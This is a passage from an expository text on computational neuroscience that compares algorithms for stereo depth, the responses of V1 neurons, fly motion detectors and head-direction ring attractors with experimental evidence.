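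By 1990, experiments with the first two designs mostly favoured parallel processing. Experiments with the last design suggested that people process simple patterns in parallel and complex ones serially. Townsend thought the answer would often vary with the conditions like this. He also thought researchers should combine several designs, because each depends on assumptions.

Townsend and Fifić later applied newer tests of serial and parallel processing to memory search, the task Sternberg had studied. These tests don't depend on a particular distribution of times. They found strong evidence for purely serial processing in some cases and purely parallel processing in others. There were striking apparent differences between individuals and between conditions that varied the timing of the stimuli. A straight line averaged over several people could therefore hide more than one algorithm, as the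 average over children's addition strategies did.

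## What did the visual cortex show about the stereo algorithms?

Behaviour can rule out an algorithm, even though it often can't identify the right one. By 1979, experiments on human vision had convinced Marr and Poggio that people don't see depth using the algorithm in their 1976 network.

### Marr and Poggio's second algorithm

They listed several findings that the network, and other cooperative models like it, could not explain:

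- Some people still see depth in a random-dot stereogram when one image is 15% larger than the other.
- People can combine the two images even when one is badly out of focus, apparently because vision matches coarse and fine detail in separate channels.
- Clinical and other evidence pointed to a few broad pools of disparity detectors. Some people, for instance, have trouble seeing depth in only one direction from the point they are looking at.
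- People see a single image only for disparities of up to 6 to 18 arcminutes (the full moon is about 30 arcminutes wide). A cooperative network would have little to do in such a small range.

The first finding is a problem because the network's connections favour constant disparity. If one image is 15% larger, disparity changes by one position about every seven positions across the image. It reaches 3, the largest disparity in the 1976 tests, only 20 positions from the centre. Eye movements also seemed important to human depth vision, but the network could in principle work without them.

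The replacement has five steps:

1. Filter each image at about twelve orientations and four sizes, from fine to coarse.
2. Find the zero-crossings, the places where a filter's output changes sign, which roughly correspond to edges. Find the ends of lines too.
3. For each filter size, match zero-crossings of the same sign between the two eyes, so that a dark-to-light edge can match only another dark-to-light edge. Consider only disparities up to about the width of the filter's central region.
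4. Use the matches from coarse filters to turn the eyes, which brings the fine filters within range.
5. Store the results in a memory for the depth and orientation of surfaces, called the 2½-D sketch.

The limit in the third step removes most false targets because a filter's zero-crossings are rarely much closer together than its width. Marr and Poggio calculated that a search over half the width in either direction would meet a false target less than 5% of the time, while a search over the full width would meet one up to half the time. When that happens, the true and false targets usually lie on opposite sides of the distance at which the eyes are aimed, and the algorithm chooses the one on the same side as the neighbouring unambiguous matches.

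They estimated that, at the centre of vision, the coarsest filters can handle disparities of up to 12 arcminutes. The finest can handle only 3, but they measure disparity to about 10 arcseconds, a sixth of an arcminute. If an object has a disparity of 10 arcminutes, only the coarse filters can match it, and their match guides the eyes towards the object's distance. These movements are accurate to about 2 arcminutes, so the remaining disparity is within range of the finest filters.

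Marr and Poggio kept the rules of uniqueness and continuity but dropped the repeated exchange of excitation and inhibition between cells. The new algorithm relies on uniqueness when it accepts an item's only possible match without further checks. It relies on continuity when it uses neighbouring matches to settle ambiguous ones, and when it assumes that an eye movement suited to a coarse match will also suit the fine detail nearby.

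An older result had seemed to favour a cooperative process. In 1967, Derek Fender and Julesz found that people could first combine a random-dot stereogram only at disparities up to about 14 arcminutes, but then kept seeing its depth as the images moved apart to about 2 degrees. Marr and Poggio attributed this persistence to the memory in the fifth step. They allowed that the cooperative algorithm of 1976 could still run within each channel if people turned out to combine disparities much larger than the filters' widths.

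Eric Grimson and Marr programmed the new algorithm, and it seemed reliable on pairs of natural images, which nobody had shown for the cooperative models. It did less well as an account of human vision. *The neurophysiology of stereoscopic vision* (Henriksen, 2017) describes both of Marr and Poggio's algorithms as "largely discounted", although physiologists have found that disparity-selective cells combine coarse and fine channels.

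### The disparity energy model

A very different account came from recordings in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area where single cells respond to both eyes. Izumi Ohzawa, Gregory DeAngelis and Ralph Freeman proposed the disparity energy model of these cells in 1990. ("Energy" here refers to squaring a signal and has nothing to do with Hopfield's energy for the stereo network.)

The model starts with simple cells. Each has a receptive field, a small region of the image in which light excites the cell at some points and suppresses it at others. As Cumming and DeAngelis (2001) explain in *The Physiology of Stereopsis*, the calculation then goes as follows:

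1. For each eye, multiply the brightness at every point by the receptive field's value there and add up the results. Call the totals *L* and *R*.
2. Add *L* and *R*. If the sum is positive, the simple cell fires in proportion to its square. If it is negative, the cell is silent, but a partner with the opposite receptive field fires instead. Together the two cells always give (*L* + *R*)².
3. Do the same with a second pair of simple cells, whose light and dark stripes are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. A complex cell adds the outputs of all four.

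The second pair makes the complex cell respond to a bar wherever it falls in the receptive field, and to black bars as well as white ones. The squaring makes it sensitive to disparity, because

(*L* + *R*)² = *L*² + *R*² + 2*LR*

The first two terms each depend on one eye alone. The last term is large and positive if both eyes' filters give strong outputs of the same sign, and negative if the signs differ. On average over many images, the complex cell therefore fires most at the disparity where the two eyes' image patches are most strongly correlated.

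This calculation doesn't match edges between the two eyes, use inhibition between cells for rival disparities, or make repeated updates. Many real V1 cells have differently shaped receptive fields in the two eyes, so they respond best to a pair of patches that no single object would produce. Cumming and DeAngelis think this is strong evidence against such cells detecting a distinctive feature in each eye and comparing the two. But the shape of the receptive fields limits the cells to disparities of about half a cycle, which reduces false matches much as the limit in Marr and Poggio's second algorithm does.

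A strong response from an energy-model cell doesn't guarantee a match. Read (2023), in *Stereopsis without correspondence*, gives a toy example in which each eye's filter can produce 1, 2 or 3. Matching patches give (1 + 1)² = 4, 16 or 36, which average 18.7, while mismatched patches give 9, 16 or 25, which average 16.7. The average response is higher for matching patches, but a mismatched 2 and 3 produces a stronger response than a matching pair of 2s.

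### Stereograms with reversed contrast

It is hard to test whether real V1 cells can tell true matches from false ones. Experimenters usually show a rapid series of random-dot patterns with the same disparity and average the responses. The false matches fall at different disparities in each pattern, so they cancel out. After averaging, even the energy model responds most to the correct disparity.

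In 1997, Bruce Cumming and Andrew Parker avoided this problem by reversing the contrast in one eye, so that every black dot in one image corresponded to a white dot in the other. People see no depth in such stereograms. V1 cells in awake monkeys still responded differently to different disparities, but their tuning curves were roughly upside down. The energy model predicts this inversion. If both filters give 3 at a cell's preferred disparity, the response is (3 + 3)² = 36, but reversing one image changes this to (3 − 3)² = 0. At a disparity where the filters used to cancel, the response rises from 0 to 36.

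The cells were therefore responding to matches that perception discards, so they had not solved the correspondence problem. Cumming and Parker did not rule out a role for V1 in seeing depth. Later areas could still solve the problem by combining the outputs of many V1 cells.

The result depends on an odd stimulus, and perception of it varies. People see depth in the geometrically correct direction when the stimulus is a single bar with reversed contrast. *Robust natural depth for anticorrelated random dot stereogram for edge stimuli* (2022) also reports robust depth in that direction, although reversed patterns in an embedded circle gave minimal depth. But Cumming and Parker reached the same conclusion with ordinary contrast in a second experiment, in 2000. They showed monkeys a circular patch of stripes and shifted it in one eye by exactly one stripe cycle. Nothing changes inside a small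 receptive field, because each stripe lands where the next one was, but the patch as a whole appears at a different depth. Nearly all the V1 cells responded according to the stripes in their receptive fields, whatever depth the animals saw.

### Why is the reversed response weaker?

In the energy model, reversing contrast only changes the sign of 2*LR*, so the inverted tuning curve should be as tall as the original. In most cells, however, it was shorter, sometimes by a factor of a hundred.

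One possibility was that higher areas suppress V1 through feedback when they fail to find a consistent match. Read, Parker and Cumming (2002) found a simpler explanation in *A simple model accounts for the response of disparity-tuned V1 neurons*. They added a threshold that sets negative values in each eye's input to zero before the two eyes' signals combine.

To see why this helps, suppose each filter gives −3, 0 or 3 equally often. The table shows the average of *L* × *R*, the part of the response that depends on disparity.

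| | Matching images | Unrelated images | Matching images, one reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Negative inputs become 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Without the threshold, reversal lowers the average by as much as matching raises it. The threshold makes the inverted response half as large as the response to matching, because matching then adds 2 to the value for unrelated images and reversal subtracts only 1.

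A threshold on the complex cell's final output can't explain cells that respond to near disparities and are suppressed by far ones, or the reverse, though it would be simpler still. A threshold that weakens the reversed response on one side of such a cell's tuning curve strengthens it on the other. Read and colleagues could reproduce these cells by letting one eye excite a simple cell and the other inhibit it. Their model also predicts that some simple cells will fire twice during each cycle of a moving striped pattern at certain disparities, and they found several such cells in monkeys.

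This showed that V1 could produce the weaker response without feedback. But when Henriksen later fitted a more general energy model to individual V1 cells, even the best-fitting versions captured only part of the weakening.

### A trained network that uses mismatches

In *"What Not" Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, Goncalves and Welchman (2017) trained a small neural network to judge depth and then compared it with V1. Its first layer had 28 kinds of binocular filter, each followed by a threshold, and its two output units stood for "near" and "far". Training adjusted 21,254 parameters, including the shapes of the filters, using 32,300 pairs of image patches. The researchers made the pairs from photographs with known depths by shifting parts of each picture sideways.

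The network classified new natural images with 99.23% accuracy and random-dot stereograms with 99.93%, though its training included no random dots. Reversing the contrast in one eye reduced accuracy to 8.83%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network's depth judgements were systematically wrong. The reversal also inverted and weakened the responses of its output units, as it does in V1 cells. Earlier modellers had added thresholds by hand to get this effect, and Read and Cumming (2017), in *Visual Perception*, thought it remarkable that the network acquired it just from learning to judge depth in natural images.

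Most of the network's filters had different shapes in the two eyes. Goncalves and Welchman removed the seven whose shapes were most alike, which should matter most if the network works by finding matches. Accuracy on random-dot stereograms stayed at 99.97%. Removing seven filters at random usually lowered accuracy considerably, and only 3.8% of random removals left it as high. They also searched for the images that most strongly activated each output unit. These showed an edge shifted sideways between the eyes, as a real object would produce. Removing the seven similar filters hardly changed these images, while removing heavily weighted filters with different shapes made them unrealistic.

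Some of this is unsurprising, because training had given the seven similar filters little weight in the output. Still, the experiment shows that *this* network can judge depth without them, which would be very hard to establish in a brain.

If the receptive field in one eye is reversed in Read's example, the squared response becomes (*L* − *R*)². All three matching pairs now give 0, however strong the pattern, while mismatched pairs give 1 or 4. Activity in such a cell is therefore evidence that the two patches don't match at its disparity. Silence is also useful, because opposite receptive fields cancel for a true match at any contrast, whereas a cell with the same receptive field in both eyes may respond weakly to a true match just because the pattern is faint. Silence doesn't prove a match, though, since different patches can produce the same filter output by chance.

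Goncalves and Welchman found a simple formula that approximates how the network combines its evidence:

log *L*(*δ*) = sum over all units of *r*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ(*δ*)

- *L*(*δ*) is the likelihood of the disparity *δ*, given the images.
- *r*ᵢ is the activity of unit *i*.
- *w*ᵢ(*δ*) is the correlation between that unit's left and right receptive fields when one is shifted by *δ*.

If the two receptive fields agree at a disparity, the weight is positive and the unit's activity counts as evidence for that disparity. If they are opposites, the weight is negative and the activity counts as evidence against that disparity. Suppose a unit with a weight of +1 for "near" has an activity of 4, and a unit with a weight of −1 has an activity of 5. The total is −1, so the evidence is against "near". The network's learned weights had a correlation of 0.89 with those in the formula. Goncalves and Welchman also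 showed that the formula is optimal under certain assumptions.

The formula explains the response to reversed contrast without invoking feedback. Reversal strongly activates the units with negative weights and barely changes those with positive weights. The total therefore switches from positive to negative, but the difference between the two sides is smaller than before.

It may also explain some facts about perception. Both people and the network judge depth better in stereograms that mix black and white dots than in those with dots of only one kind. Mixed dots produce more black-on-white mismatches at the wrong disparity, which count as evidence against that disparity. At the edge of a near object, one eye sees a strip of background that the object hides from the other eye. That strip has no match, yet people use it to see depth, and the network got the order of depths right near such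 edges. Goncalves and Welchman say that the network supplies useful signals for later processing but doesn't reproduce what people see.

### An earlier proposal, and some doubts

Read and Cumming had proposed a related role for such cells in 2007. If a cell responds best to a pair of images that no real object can produce, its activity suggests that a match at its disparity is false. They built an algorithm on this idea, which is described in a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. They proved that the algorithm always finds the correct match in simple cases where disparity is the same everywhere. It also did well on real stereo images.

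In their version, cells whose receptive fields match between the eyes signal candidate disparities, and cells with mismatched fields rule out the false ones. Goncalves and Welchman's network doesn't need separate cells for these two jobs, because every unit can provide evidence for some disparities and against others. Only 3 of its 28 filters differed between the eyes in position but not in shape.

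In their 2017 commentary, Read and Cumming questioned how literally to take the network as a model of V1. Of its 28 kinds of filter, 19 (68%) were "tuned inhibitory", meaning that they are silenced by one particular disparity and respond about equally to the rest. Only about 16% of real neurons are like this. Read and Cumming suggested that V1 has fewer of these cells, despite how informative they seem, because it also has to represent contrast, orientation and much else, whereas the network had only one task. David Hunter and Paul Hibbard trained filters to encode natural binocular images efficiently without estimating disparity, and 37% were tuned inhibitory. This fits the suggestion that the task affects the proportion, but 37% is still more than twice the figure for real cells.

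The network's output units also pool over 4,000 simple cells in different positions, which is a lot for a complex cell in V1. Read and Cumming thought these units might correspond to a later stage of vision.

### What have later experiments found?

Later experiments have often used stereograms in which only some of the dots have reversed contrast. *Specialized contributions of mid-tier stages of dorsal and ventral pathways to stereoscopic processing in macaque* (2021) explains that these are useful because reversing half the dots makes the overall correlation between the images zero, while the other half still match. People see depth in these half-matched patterns, which led some researchers to propose that the brain has a separate matching process beyond V1.

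*Neurons in Striate Cortex Signal Disparity in Half-Matched Random-Dot Stereograms* (Henriksen, Read and Cumming, 2016) found that V1 cells in monkeys already respond to disparity in these stereograms. A correlation that averages zero can still vary from pattern to pattern, and an extra non-linear step at the cell's output can turn that variation into a signal. For example, an energy unit's response might alternate between 36 and 0 at the correct disparity, and between 27 and 9 at a wrong one. Both average 18, but if the cell squares its output, the average is 648 at the correct disparity and 405 at the wrong one. According to *The psychophysics of stereopsis can be explained without invoking independent ON and OFF channels* (2019), a model with such a step also correctly predicted how dot size and density affect people's performance.

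So seeing depth in half-matched patterns doesn't require a separate matching process. But responses do become more like perception in later visual areas. *The Disparity Tuning Symmetry Explains the Degree of Solving the Correspondence Problem* (Yoshioka, Doi and colleagues, 2019) compared two such areas in monkeys, V4 and MT, and found that V4 cells came closer to solving the correspondence problem. In people, *Receptive fields from single-neuron recording and MRI reveal similar information coding for binocular depth* (2025) reports that depth tuning for fully reversed patterns persists in early visual areas but is weaker and less orderly, especially in higher areas.

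These findings fit a gradual solution that starts in V1, but they don't show that the brain weighs mismatches the way the trained network does. A more direct test would silence tuned-inhibitory cells and see whether an animal accepts more false matches.

It is also uncertain whether signals pass through V1 in only one direction, as they do in the network. Tanabe, Fu and Cang (2022), in *Strong tuning for stereoscopic depth indicates orientation-specific recurrent circuitry in tree shrew V1*, found cells in tree shrews that respond to much narrower ranges of disparity in random-dot stereograms than cells in mice do. They explained this with a model in which V1 cells influence each other. Interaction between cells was also the central idea of the 1976 network, but this result is not evidence for that network's particular wiring.

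### The rules, the algorithm or the task?

Marr and Poggio could tell from behaviour that their 1976 algorithm failed as an account of human vision. The recordings are much weaker evidence against the uniqueness and continuity rules, because those rules describe surfaces and the final map of their depths, and V1 doesn't produce that map.

Some of the evidence behind Marr and Poggio's 1979 algorithm has not held up. They expected disparity cells to fall into at least two main pools, near and far, but Cumming and DeAngelis report that the tuning of V1 cells in monkeys forms a continuum. Early descriptions of distinct near and far cells came from experiments with bars, in which changing the disparity also changes what each eye sees on its own.

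Marr and Poggio may have misdescribed the task, because their analysis included finding the same location in both images, which is already part of a procedure. The task could instead be described as finding the most probable depth given both images. Goncalves and Welchman's network solves a simple version of that task without deciding which points match, and they conclude that looking for correct matches is a suboptimal way to formulate the problem.

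That is convincing as a criticism of how researchers interpreted V1 cells, but less convincing as a claim about depth vision as a whole. The network only had to choose between near and far for a small patch of image. People see detailed shapes in random-dot stereograms, with a definite depth at each point. An account of how they do this still has to explain why they see one consistent surface and not the many others the dots allow.

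Other animals may not need to solve that problem. Read argues that scientists have modelled stereo vision too closely on our own, when evolution requires only useful behaviour. A praying mantis has to strike when prey comes within reach and turn towards the nearer of two targets. In her simulations, two simple algorithms inspired by the mantis produced this kind of behaviour without finding matches or calculating disparity.

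## Why did neither classic model of motion detection fit the fly?

Researchers can now identify the types of cell that calculate the direction of motion in the fly. For about fifty years, two algorithms were the leading candidates for this calculation. Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, tested both in some of the earliest cells in the fly's visual pathway that respond to direction, and found both mechanisms in the same cell.

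### Two ways to detect direction

A single light sensor gives the same signal whether a bright bar passes it from left to right or from right to left. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, list three things that any motion detector therefore needs: inputs from at least two places, a difference in timing between them (such as a delay on one), and a non-linear way of combining them. The combination must be non-linear because simply adding a delayed signal to an undelayed one would give the same total output over time for both directions.

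These requirements allow more than one algorithm. Suppose a detector has two sensors, A and B, and should prefer motion from A to B. The opposite direction is called its null direction.

- **The Hassenstein–Reichardt detector** delays the signal from A and multiplies it by the signal from B. When something moves from A to B, the two signals arrive together and their product is large.
- **The Barlow–Levick detector** delays the signal from B and uses it to suppress the signal from A. When something moves from B to A, the delayed signal arrives in time to cancel the other one.

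Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed their model in 1956 to explain how beetles turned as they walked on a spherical maze. The full version contains two mirror-image detectors, one for each direction, and subtracts one output from the other. In 1965, Horace Barlow and William Levick based their model on recordings from direction-selective cells in the rabbit's retina.

A pair of flashes shows how the two models differ. Suppose each flash produces a signal of 1 and the delay equals the time between flashes. The table leaves out the subtraction in the full Hassenstein–Reichardt model.

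| Detector | A alone | B alone | Sum of the two | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassenstein–Reichardt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Barlow–Levick | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both detectors give 1 for the preferred direction and 0 for the null direction, so the responses to motion alone don't distinguish them. Comparing the response to a sequence of flashes with the sum of the responses to each flash alone does. Multiplication makes the response to the preferred sequence larger than that sum, while suppression makes the response to the null sequence smaller. Smoothly moving stripes provide no separate flashes to compare, and Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, note that the two models then make identical predictions. This is the same kind of mimicry as between serial and parallel models of memory search.

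### Flashing lights at single columns

The fly's visual system consists of repeating columns, each handling one point in the visual field. Cells called T4 respond to moving bright edges and cells called T5 to moving dark ones. Both come in four subtypes, for motion up, down, forwards and backwards. The cells that feed them from earlier stages are not direction-selective. T4 and T5 cells are so small that researchers could not record from them until geneticists found ways to make chosen cells glow more brightly when their calcium level rises, a sign of activity.

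Haag and colleagues studied T4 cells that prefer upward motion. They shone light out through the fly's eye from inside its head to find the direction each column faced, then used a telescope to aim spots of light at single columns. To check their aim, they recorded from L2 cells, which belong to one column each. A spot on a neighbouring column produced less than 30% of the L2 cell's maximum response.

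They then flashed three neighbouring columns in a vertical line, for 472 milliseconds each. From bottom to top, the T4 cell responded more than the sum of its responses to the separate flashes. From top to bottom, it responded less. Next they tested pairs of neighbouring columns among four in a line, in 15 cells from 11 flies:

| Pair of columns | Upward sequence | Downward sequence |
|---|---|---|
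| Top | No enhancement | Less than the sum |
| Middle | More than the sum | Less than the sum |
| Bottom | More than the sum | No suppression |

The cell enhances preferred motion on the side where that motion enters its receptive field, and suppresses null motion on the opposite side, where null motion enters. The two classic models place their delayed inputs on these same sides. The suppression was more than a failure of the two responses to add, because a flash at the central column produced a smaller response after a flash above it than it did alone.

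A year earlier, Yvette Fisher, Marion Silies and Thomas Clandinin had concluded that T4 cells rely on enhancement. Haag and colleagues argued that the flashes in that study couldn't separate the possible mechanisms, and they showed that a stimulus can hide one of them. When they used bars 180° wide, T4 cells barely responded to single flashes, so the null sequence had almost nothing to suppress, and only enhancement appeared. With small bars, both enhancement and suppression appeared.

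In 2017, Haag and colleagues found the same arrangement in all four subtypes of both T4 and T5. Stimulus size again affected the results in T5 cells, where spots 5° across revealed suppression but little or no enhancement, while spots 8° across revealed both. Someone who used only the smaller spots might have concluded that T5 was a Barlow–Levick detector.

### A detector with three inputs

The 2016 study combined the two mechanisms in one model, which takes signals from three neighbouring columns:

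response = (1 + 5*E*) × (1 + 5*D*) ÷ (1 + 10*S*)

- *D* is the direct signal from the middle column.
- *E* is the delayed, enhancing signal from the column below, for a cell that prefers upward motion.
- *S* is the delayed, suppressing signal from the column above.

The 1s prevent division by zero and let the model respond to single flashes. Suppose the middle column is lit, so *D* is 1, and a delayed signal is 1 if its column was lit just before and 0 otherwise. During upward motion *E* is 1 and *S* is 0, and during downward motion *E* is 0 and *S* is 1. Removing a mechanism means setting its weight to zero.

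| Model | Upward | Downward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mechanisms | 36 | 0.55 | 66 |
| Enhancement only | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Suppression only | 6 | 0.55 | 11 |

The two mechanisms multiply each other's selectivity. The benefit of combining them was more striking in Haag and colleagues' simulations, which used gradual filters and moving stripes. With only one mechanism, the model responded almost as strongly to null motion as to preferred motion, while the full model stayed selective over a wide range of speeds. Real T4 and T5 cells hardly respond to null motion. They remained just as selective when the researchers blocked the output of all T4 and T5 cells, so the selectivity doesn't come from cells with opposite preferences inhibiting each other.

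Earlier experiments had not revealed this because much of the evidence for the Hassenstein–Reichardt model came from behaviour or from tangential cells, large neurons that collect signals from many T4 and T5 cells. Motion in a tangential cell's preferred direction excites it and motion in the opposite direction inhibits it, as expected from the subtraction in the model. But subtraction hides the differences between the three models. If we subtract the output of a mirror-image detector in the example above, the full model gives +35.45 for upward motion and −35.45 for downward motion. Enhancement alone gives +30 and −30, and suppression alone gives +5.45 and −5.45. These responses differ only in size, which a stronger or weaker synapse could change. The simulated tangential cells likewise showed no qualitative differences between the models.

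Haag and colleagues argue that having both mechanisms in T4 is useful, even though subtraction repairs poor selectivity, because a small difference between two large signals is easily lost in noise. It therefore helps to make the signals selective before subtracting them. Subtraction also helps tangential cells distinguish motion in one direction across the whole scene from patterns that contain opposite motions, such as the expansion a fly sees when it moves forwards. T4 and T5 cells excite inhibitory neurons called LPi cells, which inhibit tangential cells that prefer the opposite direction. According to Borst and colleagues, when researchers silenced the LPi cells, tangential cells still responded to their preferred direction but could no longer make this distinction.

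The three-input model also predicted where T4's inputs connect, and later maps of T4's synapses supported the prediction. Cells called Mi9 connect on the side where motion in the preferred direction enters, Mi1 and Tm3 in the middle, and Mi4 (along with others) on the far side. Mi4 and Mi9 respond slowly, as the delayed inputs should, while Mi1 and Tm3 respond fast. The model doesn't explain why T4 cells receive input from so many cell types instead of just three, a question that *Mechanisms of Direction Selectivity*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence, raises.

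### Is the enhancement in the voltage?

Calcium is an indirect measure of what happens in a cell's dendrites, where its inputs arrive. Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2019), in *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*, recorded the voltage of 17 T5 cells directly while flashing pairs of bars. They varied the width, position and duration of the bars and found suppression of null motion in many conditions, but no enhancement of preferred motion in any. Their earlier recordings from T4 cells had shown no enhancement either.

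One explanation is that the enhancement appears when the cell converts voltage into calcium. Suppose calcium enters only when the voltage rises by more than 6 millivolts, and each flash raises it by 5. Neither flash alone lets in any calcium, but together they raise the voltage by 10 millivolts and some enters. The voltages add, yet the calcium signal shows enhancement. Since calcium controls the release of transmitter, the next cell would still receive an enhanced signal.

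In that case, the three-input model could be right about the cell's output and wrong about the steps that produce it. Even the suppression is uncertain at this level, because a study with fluorescent voltage sensors, cited by Borst and colleagues, found neither mechanism in the voltage.

### How can one neuron multiply?

*A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* proposed that T4 cells multiply their input signals when they are released from inhibition. Mi9 cells are active in the dark and keep T4's chloride channels open. Current from excitatory inputs then leaks out through these channels and changes T4's voltage less. An upward-moving bright edge first silences Mi9, which closes the channels, so the excitation that follows has a larger effect.

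A simplified calculation shows why this resembles multiplication. Suppose that excitation pulls the voltage towards 60 millivolts above rest, that inhibition and the cell's ordinary leak both pull it back to rest, and that all three are equally strong. Adding excitation then raises the voltage by 60 × 1/3 = 20 millivolts, while removing inhibition without adding excitation leaves it at rest. Doing both raises it by 60 × 1/2 = 30 millivolts, more than the sum of the separate effects.

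Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* by recording the voltage of T4 cells and five types of input cell. Glutamate, the transmitter that Mi9 releases, lowered T4's electrical resistance by about a quarter. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value just before the voltage rose. The resistance did not rise for null motion or for dark edges.

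The researchers then used genetic tools to silence GluClα, the chloride channel that responds to glutamate. This made T4 cells less selective for direction. Their response to motion 60° away from the preferred direction was 90% of the maximum, compared with 73% in normal cells. Flies with the channel silenced in both T4 and T5 also turned too much in response to moving bright edges and couldn't keep a dark bar in front of them as they walked.

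The excessive turning helps to answer an earlier objection. Borst and colleagues had objected to this mechanism because silencing Mi9 and reducing GluClα slightly *increased* turning, when a loss of enhancement might be expected to weaken it. But without the channel, T4 is permanently in the sensitive state that it normally enters only during preferred motion. Groschner and colleagues found that the channel lowers the peak voltage for other directions but doesn't raise it for preferred motion. "Enhancement" therefore describes the comparison with separate inputs, and could mislead someone into expecting the cell to respond less without the channel.

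This is strong evidence that T4 can perform something like multiplication in its dendrites. But it comes mostly from moving edges, so it doesn't explain why pairs of flashes produced no enhancement in the voltage. The same mechanism also can't explain enhancement in T5, whose dendrites lack GluClα and receive excitatory input on the corresponding side. T4 and T5 may carry out the same algorithm with different parts, or they may only look alike in their calcium signals.

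### A trained network with the fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled the circuit from its task and wiring, without using recordings of neural activity. They copied their network's connections from the fly's connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, whereas Goncalves and Welchman let training shape their network's binocular filters. The fly network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Training adjusted 734 numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds and how strong a single synapse between two types is. If every neuron could connect to every other, there would be about 2.2 billion numbers to set.

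They trained 50 copies to estimate motion in scenes from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film, and compared the ten best with published recordings. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and that T4 and T5 are direction-selective while their main inputs are not. Networks with the right wiring but random settings predicted light and dark preferences well but direction selectivity poorly. Networks whose wiring specified only which *types* of cell connect predicted activity poorly even after training.

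Even the wiring and the task together didn't determine a single solution. Among the 50 networks, the T4 cells that should prefer upward motion fell into three groups:

| Preference of these T4 cells | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The errors of the first two groups differ by less than half a per cent. In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9 had swapped preferences for light and dark, which reversed T4's preferred direction. One measurement of T4 or either of these inputs in a real fly is enough to choose between the two groups. The network is therefore most useful for narrowing the options and showing which recording would decide between those that remain.

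In the best group, T4's selectivity comes mainly from the timing of inhibition from Mi4. The simulated voltages show suppression of null motion but no enhancement of preferred motion, which agrees with Gruntman and colleagues. This is weak support for their side of the dispute because the model's neurons add up their inputs and have no variable electrical resistance. They could not have learned the mechanism that Groschner and colleagues found, even if it would have been useful.

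The network also predicted that T4 cells with the same preference strengthen one another's responses. *Homotypic dendritic interactions constrain growth and receptor distribution in Drosophila T4 neurons* reports that T4 cells still function after losing their neighbours of the same subtype. Such connections may help when a whole scene moves, but a T4 cell doesn't seem to need them to detect motion.

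### Inhibition that runs backwards

The classic models and the three-input model are all feedforward, meaning that signals pass only from the eye towards the motion detectors. *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila* (Henning, Ketkar and colleagues, 2026) studied two types of inhibitory cell, C2 and C3, that send signals back towards the eye. Blocking either type made T4 less direction-selective, and blocking both had a larger effect. Blocking C2 also made T5 less selective, but blocking C3 alone did not. Blocking both types increased the responses of T4 and T5 to null motion.

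C2 has no direct connection to T4, and C3 supplies only about 2% of T4's synapses, so much of this suppression probably happens before signals reach T4. Blocking C2 made the responses of Mi1, one of T4's main excitatory inputs, larger and slower. The three-input model treats such inputs as fixed filters and puts all the suppression in T4, but Henning and colleagues' results suggest that feedback has already sharpened the signals T4 receives.

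If much of the inhibition acts on earlier cells, that could also reconcile two older results. Drugs that blocked inhibition throughout the fly's visual system abolished direction selectivity in T4 and T5, but removing the main receptor for that inhibition from T5 alone reduced it only slightly.

Flies with C2 or C3 silenced still turned strongly in the right direction, even though their T4 cells were less selective. The later subtraction might hide this loss of selectivity, as it does in the simulations. The main change was in timing. Normal flies turned most strongly 300 to 400 milliseconds after a bright edge began to move and then slowed down, while flies without working C2 cells kept turning for as long as the edge moved. When two edges followed each other half a second apart, these flies made what looked like one continuous turn.

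## Which algorithms from theory found support in the brain?

The fly also tracks which way it is facing, apparently using an algorithm that theorists had proposed for rats about twenty years earlier. Two other algorithms from theory have considerable support, one for learning to predict rewards and one for deciding from noisy evidence, though researchers still argue about both.

In all three cases, researchers found neurons whose activity rises and falls with a variable in the algorithm. This activity may only correlate with the variable. It also has a causal role if later steps use it, so that changing the activity changes what the animal does or learns.

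### A ring of cells that holds a heading

An animal walking in the dark can work out which way it is facing by adding up its turns. This requires a memory that holds exactly one heading, keeps it while the animal stands still, and shifts it by the size of each turn. In 1984, James Ranck reported cells in the rat's brain that fire only when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. These head-direction cells keep their directional tuning for some time after the lights go out.

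*A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, by Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues in the 1990s, arranges model cells in a ring by preferred direction. Neighbouring cells excite each other and distant cells inhibit each other, much as compatible and competing matches do in Marr and Poggio's stereo network. As a result, the only stable state is a single cluster of active cells, usually called a bump, which can sit anywhere on the ring. Such networks are called ring attractors.

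Two more sets of cells, called rotation cells, move the bump, one for right turns and one for left. Each rotation cell receives input from the head-direction cell at its own position and from the balance organs of the inner ear, and it fires only if both inputs are active. If the rat faces east and turns right, the right-turn cell at east receives both inputs and fires. Other right-turn cells receive only the turn input, and the left-turn cell at east receives only the heading input, so they don't fire. The active cell excites the head-direction cells just to the right of east and the bump moves there, which activates the next rotation cell. A faster turn gives a stronger input and moves the bump faster.

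Skaggs and colleagues drew the cells in a circle only to make the model easier to explain and said the circle did not reflect the anatomy, but the corresponding anatomy in the fly is roughly circular. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, imaged cells whose branches fill the wedges of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain. The fly walked on a ball in a virtual-reality arena, and as it turned, a single bump of activity moved around the doughnut.

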